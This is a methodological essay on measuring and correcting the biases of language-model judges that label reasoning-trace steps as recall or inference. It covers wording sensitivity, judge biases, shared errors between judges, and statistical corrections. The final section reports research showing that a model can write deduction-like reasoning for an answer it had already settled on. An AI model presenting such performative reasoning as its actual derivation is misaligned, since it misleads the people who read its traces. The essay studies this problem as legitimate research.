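Changing the label order, the label codes or the wording has little effect on this judge's labels, except for wording 5, one of the four rewordings. With wording 5, 20 steps move from inference to recall, and kappa with the original is only 0.72.

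The original prompt defines recall as a fact that the question and earlier sentences do not contain "and that does not follow from them". Wording 5 says "a fact that is new at this point in the trace", which omits the second condition and so changes the definition. Two people approved wording 5 beforehand without noticing this. Nearly all of the 20 steps are conclusions such as "Thus Texas has more people", which is new at that point but follows from the two population figures.

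The researcher can drop wording 5 from the results, provided they disclose this in the write-up and print both versions. The reason for dropping it comes from the text of the prompts, so it would hold even if the labels had agreed. Dropping a wording only because its labels disagree would make almost any judge look stable.

Over the 12 remaining runs, 180 of the 200 steps always get the same label, 90 of them recall and 90 inference. Of the other 20, 16 vary between runs of the same prompt and four change only with the wording or the label order. People should label these 20. Until they have, recall could make up from 45% of the sample, if all 20 are inference, to 55%, if all 20 are recall. This range supports a claim that recall makes up at least 40% of the sample, but not a claim that it makes up more than half.

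## Biases from the text and from the choice of judge

A judge can pass the rewording test and still make the same mistake under every wording. Suppose a judge wrongly labels as inference one in five recalled facts that begin with "so". If one model writes "so" before 40% of its recalled facts and another before 10%, the judge will mislabel 8% of the first model's recalled facts for this reason and 2% of the second's. A researcher could mistake this gap for a real difference between the models.

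A search found no controlled measurement of the biases below for recall/inference labels. The evidence comes from judges that grade answers, check logic or classify other text, so each bias is described with a test that researchers can run on their own judge.

### Biases that do not apply

The best-known bias of language-model judges is a preference for the first of two answers. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed judges from four model families pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases.

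A judge that labels individual steps does not compare two answers, so it cannot favor one for its position or length. It also assigns labels instead of scores, so it cannot score too generously. The order of the labels in the prompt can still affect its output, as can the order of the steps when one call labels many of them.

### Connectives

"Therefore" usually introduces a conclusion and "recall that" usually introduces a fact, so a judge that relied on these words would often be right. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, uses the same shortcut and lists "therefore", "thus", "hence" and "so" among words that mark deduction and firm conclusions. The shortcut fails when a model writes "so" before a remembered fact.

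Language models pick up information from connectives, though unevenly. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested what models infer about invented words from the connectives around them. Thirteen of 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance on the group that includes causal connectives, but all 17 were at chance on connectives of concession, such as "although".

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to find places in reasoning traces where a model changes its approach. To discourage GPT-4o from relying on cue words alone, the prompts required both a verbal cue and a real change, and one version told it to ignore rhetorical connectives. GPT-4o agreed with people on 75.8% of cases (kappa 0.51), while people agreed with each other on 70.3% (kappa 0.42). This overall agreement is encouraging, but it does not show how GPT-4o judged cases where the cue and the content conflicted.

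A minimal pair tests this directly. It consists of two texts that differ in one feature, which should leave the label unchanged. For connectives, three versions of each sentence are useful:

| No cue | With "therefore" | With "recall that" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas has 39.53m people. | Therefore, Texas has 39.53m people. | Recall that Texas has 39.53m people. | recall |
| Texas has more people. | Therefore, Texas has more people. | Recall that Texas has more people. | inference |

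The second row assumes that the trace has already given both population figures. A reasonable first test would use fifty recall steps and fifty inference steps from real traces. A fourth version with a neutral opening such as "Now," shows how many labels change when any word is added. If the judge labels 46 of 50 facts as recall without a cue, 45 with "Now," and 36 with "Therefore," then "therefore" reduces the number of recall labels by about nine beyond the effect of an extra word.

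Some of these sentences are odd, and a judge may treat odd sentences differently. The reverse test, deleting connectives that the model wrote itself, is also worth running. A good candidate would be the sentence in the card problem that begins with "So" and then defines probability.

### Long or confident reasoning

A bare assertion may look like a conclusion if it follows several sentences of careful-sounding thought. The nearest evidence concerns truth. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. These are the results for three judges on factual questions that Qwen3-8B had answered, recalculated as shares of the wrong and right answers:

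| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues describe the stronger judges as more selective, which is true of how Claude treated wrong answers. But Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers after reading the reasoning, so it seems to have become stricter in general. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading it.

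These percentages do not apply to recall/inference labels, which do not depend on whether a statement is true. If fluent reasoning affects these labels, it probably biases them towards inference, because the surrounding text makes a recalled fact look inferred.

To test whether careful-sounding language affects the judge's label, one can keep the labelled sentence identical and change only the text before it. In one version, "Texas has 39.53m people" follows the question directly. In the other, it follows "Let me work through this carefully. I want to be sure of each part before I go on." The added sentences contain no premise, so the correct label is still recall. A third version, with irrelevant text of the same length, separates the effect of careful-sounding language from the effect of length. Comparing "Texas definitely has 39.53m people" with "I think Texas has 39.53m people" tests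 the effect of expressed confidence.

### Position in the trace

Facts often appear early in a model's reasoning and conclusions late. A judge that relies on position could label a late fact as inference or an early inference as recall. These errors would make the pattern look stronger than it is, which matters if the research question is when models recall facts.

Position clearly affects some other judgements. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% with the statements at the start and 39.2% with them at the end.

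An irrelevant statement about the Earth's orbit can test whether position affects recall/inference labels. As long as the rest of the trace doesn't mention or imply the Earth's orbit, the statement is recall wherever it appears, so nobody has to label it by hand. A tester can put it near the start of 50 traces and near the end of copies of the same traces, then compare the detection rates. For inference, the tester can insert a short block such as "Ann has 3 apples. Ben has 5. So Ben has more." and move the whole block, because the conclusion has to stay with its premises. Irrelevant sentences stand out, so the detection rates will probably be too high, but the difference between positions is still useful.

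A second position effect can occur when the judge labels many steps in one call, because the labels it has already written can influence the next one. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this by grading 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. The items were independent, so the batch should have made no difference. On harmful comments and short student answers, putting the items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions for five small models and 6% to 15% for four larger ones.

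Most of the effect came from an item's position in the batch and the order of the other items. Which items shared the batch mattered less. Both the neighbouring texts and the model's earlier verdicts contributed. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed.

Some of the effect of grading in batches is bias rather than noise, because even a majority vote over 15 random batches disagreed with one-at-a-time grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. On star ratings, where the right answer is usually obvious, regrading in a new batch changed fewer than 4% of decisions.

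*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to batching. On 3,962 expert-labelled tweets, six of eight models stayed within 2 points of their one-at-a-time accuracy with up to 100 items per prompt. The two findings are compatible, because some labels can change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving accuracy almost the same. Batching may therefore be fine for an overall accuracy figure but risky for a claim about where in a trace recall happens.

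Steps in a trace depend on each other, so shuffling them would change the correct labels. A better test keeps the text fixed and moves the batch. The first call gives the judge the trace up to sentence 35 and requests labels for sentences 21 to 30. The second call gives it the same text and requests labels for sentences 26 to 35. Sentences 26 to 30 are therefore labeled twice, at the end of the first batch and at the start of the second.

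If many of those labels change, the ambiguous steps should be labeled one at a time. Xie and Alanwar recommend combining this with a cached prefix, where the system stores its processing of the shared text and reuses it in later calls. This suits traces well because each call begins with the same question and earlier sentences, and it avoids much of the extra computation.

### Truth leaking into type

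A judge may be less likely to label a claim as a fact if the claim is false. The definition Jin and colleagues used encourages this, but it could also happen under a better definition.

The best evidence comes from logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They asked models whether each conclusion followed from its premises, whatever its truth in the real world. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, was right this often:

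| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Argument valid | 100% | 61% |
| Argument invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this bias as the average accuracy lost when truth and validity conflict, about 35 points here. They also found that models represent truth and validity similarly, and that shifting a model's internal activity in the direction associated with truth could change whether it judged an argument valid. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared task for researchers that now lowers a system's score for confusing truth with validity.

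Judging whether a step is valid is quite different from judging whether it is recall or inference, but both tasks require the model to ignore truth, so judges that fail at one may fail at the other. That would seriously distort studies of errors. For example, suppose 20 of 100 recalled facts are false, and a judge recognizes 90% of the true ones as recall but only 60% of the false ones. It labels 72 true facts and 12 false facts as recall, so the error rate among recalled facts appears to be 14% instead of 20%. The other eight false facts are labeled as inference, where they look like bad reasoning. This could be another reason why Jin and colleagues traced so few errors to memory.

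The minimal pair, which differs by one digit, is "Texas has 29.53m people", which was correct in 2021, and "Texas has 39.53m people", the false version from the first example. Both are recall. For inference, each figure goes in a trace that also gives California's population as 39.24m and ends with the conclusion the two figures support. The correct Texas figure leads to the conclusion that California has more people, and the false one to the conclusion that Texas does. Both conclusions are inference, although the second is false.

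A falsehood can only affect a judge's label if the judge can detect it, so the test needs both famous and obscure facts. If the judge stops labelling famous facts as recall when they are made false, but still labels false versions of obscure facts as recall, truth is probably affecting the label. If the judge stops labelling both as recall, something else about the altered sentences may be responsible.

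Letting the judge reason before it answers may help. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the loss that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured fell from 35 to about 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to about 1 for Qwen3-14B.

### A default label

When a step is unclear, a judge may default to one label. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an example in a task where models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

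For recall and inference there are only hints, such as the lopsided match rates of 2024, which the definitions could also explain.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* deliberately has the judge answer "no" when it is unsure whether a trace changes course, which makes the count of such changes conservative. A two-label scheme has no conservative default, because keeping doubtful steps out of one class puts them in the other.

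Researchers can find a judge's default label by replacing some steps with "[text missing]", keeping the text around them, and making the judge choose between recall and inference. The missing steps have no right answer, so 95 recall labels out of 100 would show a default towards recall. The default may differ by subject, with inference more likely in algebra and recall in history, so the test should use the same mix of traces as the study.

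The second half of the test runs the judge on real steps with two versions of the prompt, one of which also allows the label "unclear". If adding that option removes 30 recall labels and only five inference labels, the judge had been labelling most of its doubtful cases as recall.

### Text from the judge's own family

Judges often favour answers that they or related models wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied this bias in single yes-or-no verdicts, the closest setting to step labelling, using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". It measured how often a judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion. Dividing the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs gives a measure of self-preference, where 1 means none.

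On the instruction-following test, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On a coding test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's bias is probably less serious than a ratio of 20 suggests, because 97% of its verdicts there were right and the ratio compares two small error rates. An increase from 0.1% to 2% would also give a ratio of 20. On medical answers, where the criteria are more subjective, Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own work, with a ratio of 0.71.

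Awuni and colleagues found that, in paired comparisons, judges supported answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 points more than other judges did. Familiar wording may explain much of this difference. Each word or piece of a word in same-family text was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

Removing model names from the prompt is sensible but may not reduce bias much, since writing style can matter as well as names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Telling them that a selection was their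 own raised its score, even when this was untrue.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three models after adjusting for answer quality and for how the other judges scored.

It is unclear what self-preference would do to recall/inference labels, since neither label is a compliment. The effect could easily be zero. A more plausible risk is that a judge interprets familiar phrases differently from unfamiliar ones. To test for this, have judges from two families label traces from both. Suppose these are the shares of steps labelled recall:

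| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 50% | 44% |
| Judge from family B | 44% | 42% |

To measure the effect of a match between judge and author, the comparison should hold the text fixed and change the judge. The gap between 50% and 44% in the first row compares different texts, and model A's text may really contain more recall. Awuni and colleagues found that a similar comparison in their data mostly measured which family wrote better answers (the correlation was 0.95). Judge A labels 6 points more recall than judge B on A's text and 2 points more on B's text, so 4 points depend on the match between judge and author. Human labels are needed to find out which judge is wrong, because judge A may be more accurate on text from a related model.

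Minimal pairs can isolate the effect of style on the judge's labels. A model from each family rewrites the same 100 steps without changing their content, and the researcher compares the labels for the two versions. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family that wrote none of the traces.

### Errors that judges share

Taking a majority vote among several judges works well against these problems if the judges make different mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue against counting related models as separate evidence, citing Kohli's estimate that nine judges supplied about two votes' worth of independent information.

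Kohli used nine models from seven families and took the majority of 100 human labels per item as the correct answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

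The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them.

People also disagree about some of the sentences on which the judges made "errors", but this explains little of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Answer order cannot explain the result either, since the judges saw one item at a time. Labelling single items also makes Kohli's task more relevant to step labelling than most research on panels, though the two tasks still differ.

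Using judges from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. The average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

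Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number of judges but does not always improve accuracy. A mixture of 11 models had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict a vote's accuracy.

Having the judges reason first may reduce truth leakage, but it could make this problem worse. In Kohli's test, it raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

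Shared errors for recall and inference can be measured by marking where each judge is wrong on the human-labeled steps and applying the formula. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time. Judges that are wrong on 10% of steps would need roughly 650 steps to produce as many errors.

Because there are only two labels, judges that are wrong about the same step give it the same wrong label, and their shared error looks like consensus. If people reviewed only the steps on which the judges disagree, they would miss these errors. People should also label a random sample of the unanimous steps, and the minimal pairs should be used to test the panel's majority vote as well as each judge.

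## Correcting counts and comparisons for labelling errors

Better prompts and judges reduce labelling errors but don't eliminate them. A researcher who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the totals without knowing which labels are wrong. The studies below tested such corrections on graded answers and classified documents, not on recall and inference, but the arithmetic is the same for any two labels.

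### From the judge's count to the true share

Suppose the hypothetical judge labels half of 10,000 steps as recall. On 100 steps that people had already labelled, it correctly labelled 54 of 60 recall steps and 26 of 40 inference steps, so its detection rates are 90% for recall and 65% for inference.

Its recall labels include both real recall steps and mislabelled inferences. Let $\theta$ be the true recall share, and $d_R$ and $d_I$ the detection rates for recall and inference. The share the judge reports is then

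$$p = \theta d_R + (1-\theta)(1-d_I).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + d_I - 1}{d_R + d_I - 1} = \frac{0.50 + 0.65 - 1}{0.90 + 0.65 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.55} \approx 0.27.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

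The correction is large because most of these steps are inferences, which this judge often mislabels as recall. It correctly labels about 2,450 steps as recall, but also gives that label to about 2,550 inferences. It would report 35% recall for a text that contained none and 90% for a text that contained only recall. If it reports a share well outside that range, its detection rates must have changed. It overstates recall when the true share is below 78% and understates it when the true share is higher.

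### How precise the 27% is

A small error in a detection rate has a large effect. If the judge really recognises 70% of inferences instead of 65%, the corrected share is 33%. With $n$ steps labelled by the judge, and $m_R$ recall steps and $m_I$ inferences labelled by people, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d_R+d_I-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 d_I(1-d_I)}{m_I} + \frac{\theta^2 d_R(1-d_R)}{m_R}}.$$

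For this example it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.000025 + 0.003008 + 0.000112}}{0.55} \approx 0.102.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 20 percentage points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 47%. (A small-sample version that Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer gives 4% to 45%.)

The judge's 10,000 labels contribute less than 1% of the variance, so running it on more steps would hardly help. Nearly all the rest comes from the 40 human-labelled inferences. If the detection rates stay the same, larger or differently divided samples give these intervals:

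| Recall steps labelled by people | Inferences labelled by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 7% to 47% |
| 19 | 81 | 12% to 43% |
| 240 | 160 | 17% to 37% |
| 600 | 400 | 21% to 34% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each class first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the classes. If the extra inferences come from steps that the judge labelled as inference, the researcher has to reweight the sample before calculating detection rates. Sampling more steps from a subject with many inferences avoids the reweighting, if the judge performs equally well on that subject.

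It may be better to use only human labels. If people labelled 100 steps drawn at random from the 10,000, their labels would give an interval of about 9 points either way, less than half as wide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels used alone. If the judge's two detection rates are equal, they must exceed about 85%, and even at 90% the judge helps only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

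The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful when the human labels come from a different collection than the one being corrected. That is the case here, since people marked 60% of their steps as recall and the corrected share is 27%. The formula works when the two collections have different mixes of labels, but only if the detection rates are the same in both.

### A false difference between two models

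Suppose two models both have a true recall share of 40%, but the judge makes different mistakes on their text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall share | 40% | 40% |
| Detection rate for recall | 90% | 75% |
| Detection rate for inference | 65% | 85% |
| Share the judge reports | 57% | 39% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected with model A's rates | 40% | 7% |

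The judge's labels produce a false 18-point difference between the models, and labelling more steps will not remove it. Correcting both models' counts with model A's error rates increases the difference to 33 points, which is worse than making no correction. Researchers therefore need to estimate the error rates separately for each model or subject they compare.

The 2024 study by Jin and colleagues suggests that recall/inference labelling rates vary between datasets. If its tags are correct, the judge recognised 71% of reason steps on StrategyQA and 78% on CommonsenseQA. Correcting the CommonsenseQA count with the StrategyQA rates would give a recall share of 7%, whereas the tags give 17%.

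Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in grading. Judges read two models' reasoning on multiple-choice exam questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But Mistral Large, one of the judges, marked as correct 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. Correcting each model with its own rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

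The interval was so wide because the correction divides by $d_R + d_I - 1$, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random labelling, and it was only 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler recommends comparing J between models and treating a clear difference as a warning. However, the two models in the invented example have similar values of J, 0.55 and 0.60, even though their detection rates differ by 15 and 20 points. It is better to compare the detection rates directly, and Fiedler also asks researchers to report them.

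Errors can also cancel by chance in a comparison. On law questions, Mistral Large rated both models about 70% accurate when the true figures were 33% and 31%, but the difference it reported between them was almost exactly right.

### Correcting the count with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure the judge's net error directly. This avoids both detection rates and division by J. For the same 10,000 steps, the procedure could run as follows:

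1. The judge labels every step and reports 50.0% recall.
2. People label 400 of the steps, drawn at random, and mark 112 as recall, or 28.0%.
3. On those 400 steps the judge reports 202 recall steps, or 50.5%, so it overstates recall by 22.5 points.
4. Subtracting 22.5 from 50.0 gives a corrected share of 27.5%.

With $p_{\text{all}}$ for the judge's share on all steps, and $p_{\text{hand}}$ and $h$ for the judge's and people's shares on the random sample, the estimate is

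$$\hat\theta = p_{\text{all}} - (p_{\text{hand}} - h).$$

With this judge, the basic method is slightly worse than using the human labels alone. If it finds 101 of the 112 recall steps, the interval is 4.8 points either way, compared with 4.4 for the 400 human labels. Its mistakes add more noise than its extra labels remove. A later version gives the judge's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{hand}}).$$

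A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, and that with a well-chosen weight the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 27.8%, plus or minus 3.8 points. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 520 human labels, about 120 more than the 400 used here. If both detection rates were 95%, it would take about 1,570 human labels to match the precision of the 400 combined with the judge.

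In Fiedler's tests, the weighted version with separate human labels for each model was the most reliable method overall. It still put Gemma 14.9 points ahead on biology, three times the true difference, which fell outside the method's interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points.

Prediction-powered inference fails if the human-labelled steps have a different mix of labels from the rest. Suppose a researcher reuses the older 100 steps, of which 60 are recall. The judge labels 68 of them as recall, so it appears to overstate recall by only 8 points, and the corrected share is 42% instead of 27%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives the right share because the judge's detection rates are the same in both sets. A fresh random sample is therefore better if people can label one. Otherwise, the Rogan-Gladen correction is a reasonable fallback.

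With 400 random human labels for each of the two invented models, the estimated difference would be zero, plus or minus about 6 points. With 100 each, the margin would be about 11 points, which is narrow enough to show that the 18-point gap is false but too wide to detect a real difference of 5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides R software for planning such samples.

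These margins apply only if people label no more than one step per trace. If they label several, the researcher should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole traces.

Both corrections can handle the four-label codebook. Prediction-powered inference can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires estimating how often the judge confuses each label with every other, which is 12 error rates for four labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging rare categories when there are too few examples.

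### When some steps are more likely to be checked

A simple random sample may contain too few steps from a rare subject. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) sets out design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers check some steps more often than others, as long as every step has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The judge labels everything and people label the selected steps. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information, such as the subject. The researcher divides the data into groups so that the prediction for a step never comes from a model trained on that step's human label. Each step then gets an adjusted value:

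$$\tilde Y = \hat g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - \hat g).$$

Here $\hat g$ is the predicted probability that a person would label the step recall, $\pi$ is the step's chance of being selected for human checking, and $R$ is 1 if people checked the step and 0 otherwise. The human label $Y$ is 1 for recall and 0 for inference.

Suppose people check one step in 25 and the prediction is 0.5 for all 25. If the checked step is an inference, its adjusted value is 0.5 + 25 × (0 − 0.5) = −12. That is meaningless for a single step, but the other 24 steps are each worth 0.5, so the 25 values add up to zero. If the checked step is recall, its value is 13 and the total is 25. The label of the checked step is thus counted 25 times, and the total would be the same for any other prediction shared by all 25 steps.

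The average of the adjusted values estimates the recall share. Researchers can also use the adjusted values in a regression, for example to test whether recall becomes less common later in a trace. Using raw labels in a regression is risky. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate and found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

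The same paper also estimated the share of real texts in each class, using 100 human labels per dataset. On a misinformation dataset, where the language model was 78% accurate, shares estimated from its raw labels were off by 9 percentage points on average. Design-based supervised learning removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was 57% accurate, its labels barely helped: the typical error was 4.9 points with design-based supervised learning and 5.0 with human labels alone.

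The method fails if annotators skip difficult steps, because the real selection probabilities are then unknown. It also can't correct for traces that had no chance of selection, such as those above a length limit or those collected later. Like the other corrections, it depends on the accuracy of the human labels, so if annotators misapply the codebook, it moves the estimate towards their mistake.

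### Deciding whether a judge can replace a person

Some researchers want to know whether a judge can replace a human annotator, which is a separate question from how to correct totals. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others.

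Suppose Ann, Ben and the judge label a step as recall, and Cara labels it as inference. With Cara left out, the judge wins because it matches both Ann and Ben, while Cara matches neither. If the judge and Cara match Ann and Ben equally well, both get credit.

The judge beats a person if its share of credits is significantly higher than that person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The allowance is 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the people, after adjusting for multiple tests. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting.

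The allowance can let a judge pass even if it misses many of the inferences. In the earlier sample of 200 steps, 180 are recall. If three experts agree on every step, each earns credit on 100% of the steps, while the invented judge, which gets 25 wrong, earns credit on 87.5%. The judge passes, even though it misses seven of the 20 inferences. The paper offers a variant for unbalanced labels, which would be the better choice here.

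*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. The test repeatedly draws three or more human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much overall agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10% of its original level. The invented judge would fail this test on the 200 steps because the people never disagree, so the test allows no increase in disagreement.

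About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best of five prompting methods. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because picking the best of five results favours lucky ones.

The totals or comparisons from a judge that passes either test can still be wrong. A judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with one another while making most of its mistakes in one direction.

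### When the choice of judge or prompt changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from the models' labels with the result from human labels.

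The models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time at best and 50% at worst, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a false difference in 26% of the cases without one. When there was a real difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and got its direction wrong 4% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

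The paper uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from such choices, whether or not the researcher intends them. They are easy to produce deliberately. In 94% of the cases without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. In 68% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A researcher could similarly try several judges on recall and inference and report only the one whose labels make a new training method appear to work.

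Mixing human and model labels without correcting for labelling errors gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Correction methods such as design-based supervised learning greatly reduced that rate, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Human labels alone did best overall, although 1,000 of them still led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. A low false-positive rate is not enough to recommend a method, since random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time but missed 93% of the real differences.

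Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and settings before the analysis, and reporting every combination tried. For recall and inference, these choices should also include the codebook, how to treat mixed steps, and the correction method. Researchers can also correct the result from each prompt using human labels for the same random sample. If one wording gives 50% recall and another 60%, both corrected shares should be close to 27%, because each correction subtracts that wording's own error.

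## What a correct label says about the model that wrote the text

If the judge and several careful people all label "Thus Texas has more people" as inference, they agree on what the sentence does in the text. Many researchers then make a claim about the model, for example that it reasoned its way to the answer. That claim also requires that the model worked out the conclusion when it wrote the sentence, and that this work affected the answer. Neither follows from the label, because a model that had its answer before it wrote the first word could produce the same sentence.

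Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that this training favours traces that help produce correct answers but does not require the traces to be valid derivations.

### A deduction for an answer the model already had

A model that has memorised the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 can still write out the pairs 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on before it gives 5,050. The judge should label those steps as inference, even if the model did not need them.

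In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. They compared its predictions with those of a second language model that read only the text so far. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence from the start, and its confidence stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A judge could correctly label many of those steps as inference, even though the probe could already predict the answer before R1 wrote them.

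On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and stayed there in 215 of 522 traces. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose at roughly the same pace as the accuracy of the model reading the text. An inference label is therefore probably better evidence of actual inference on hard questions than on easy ones.

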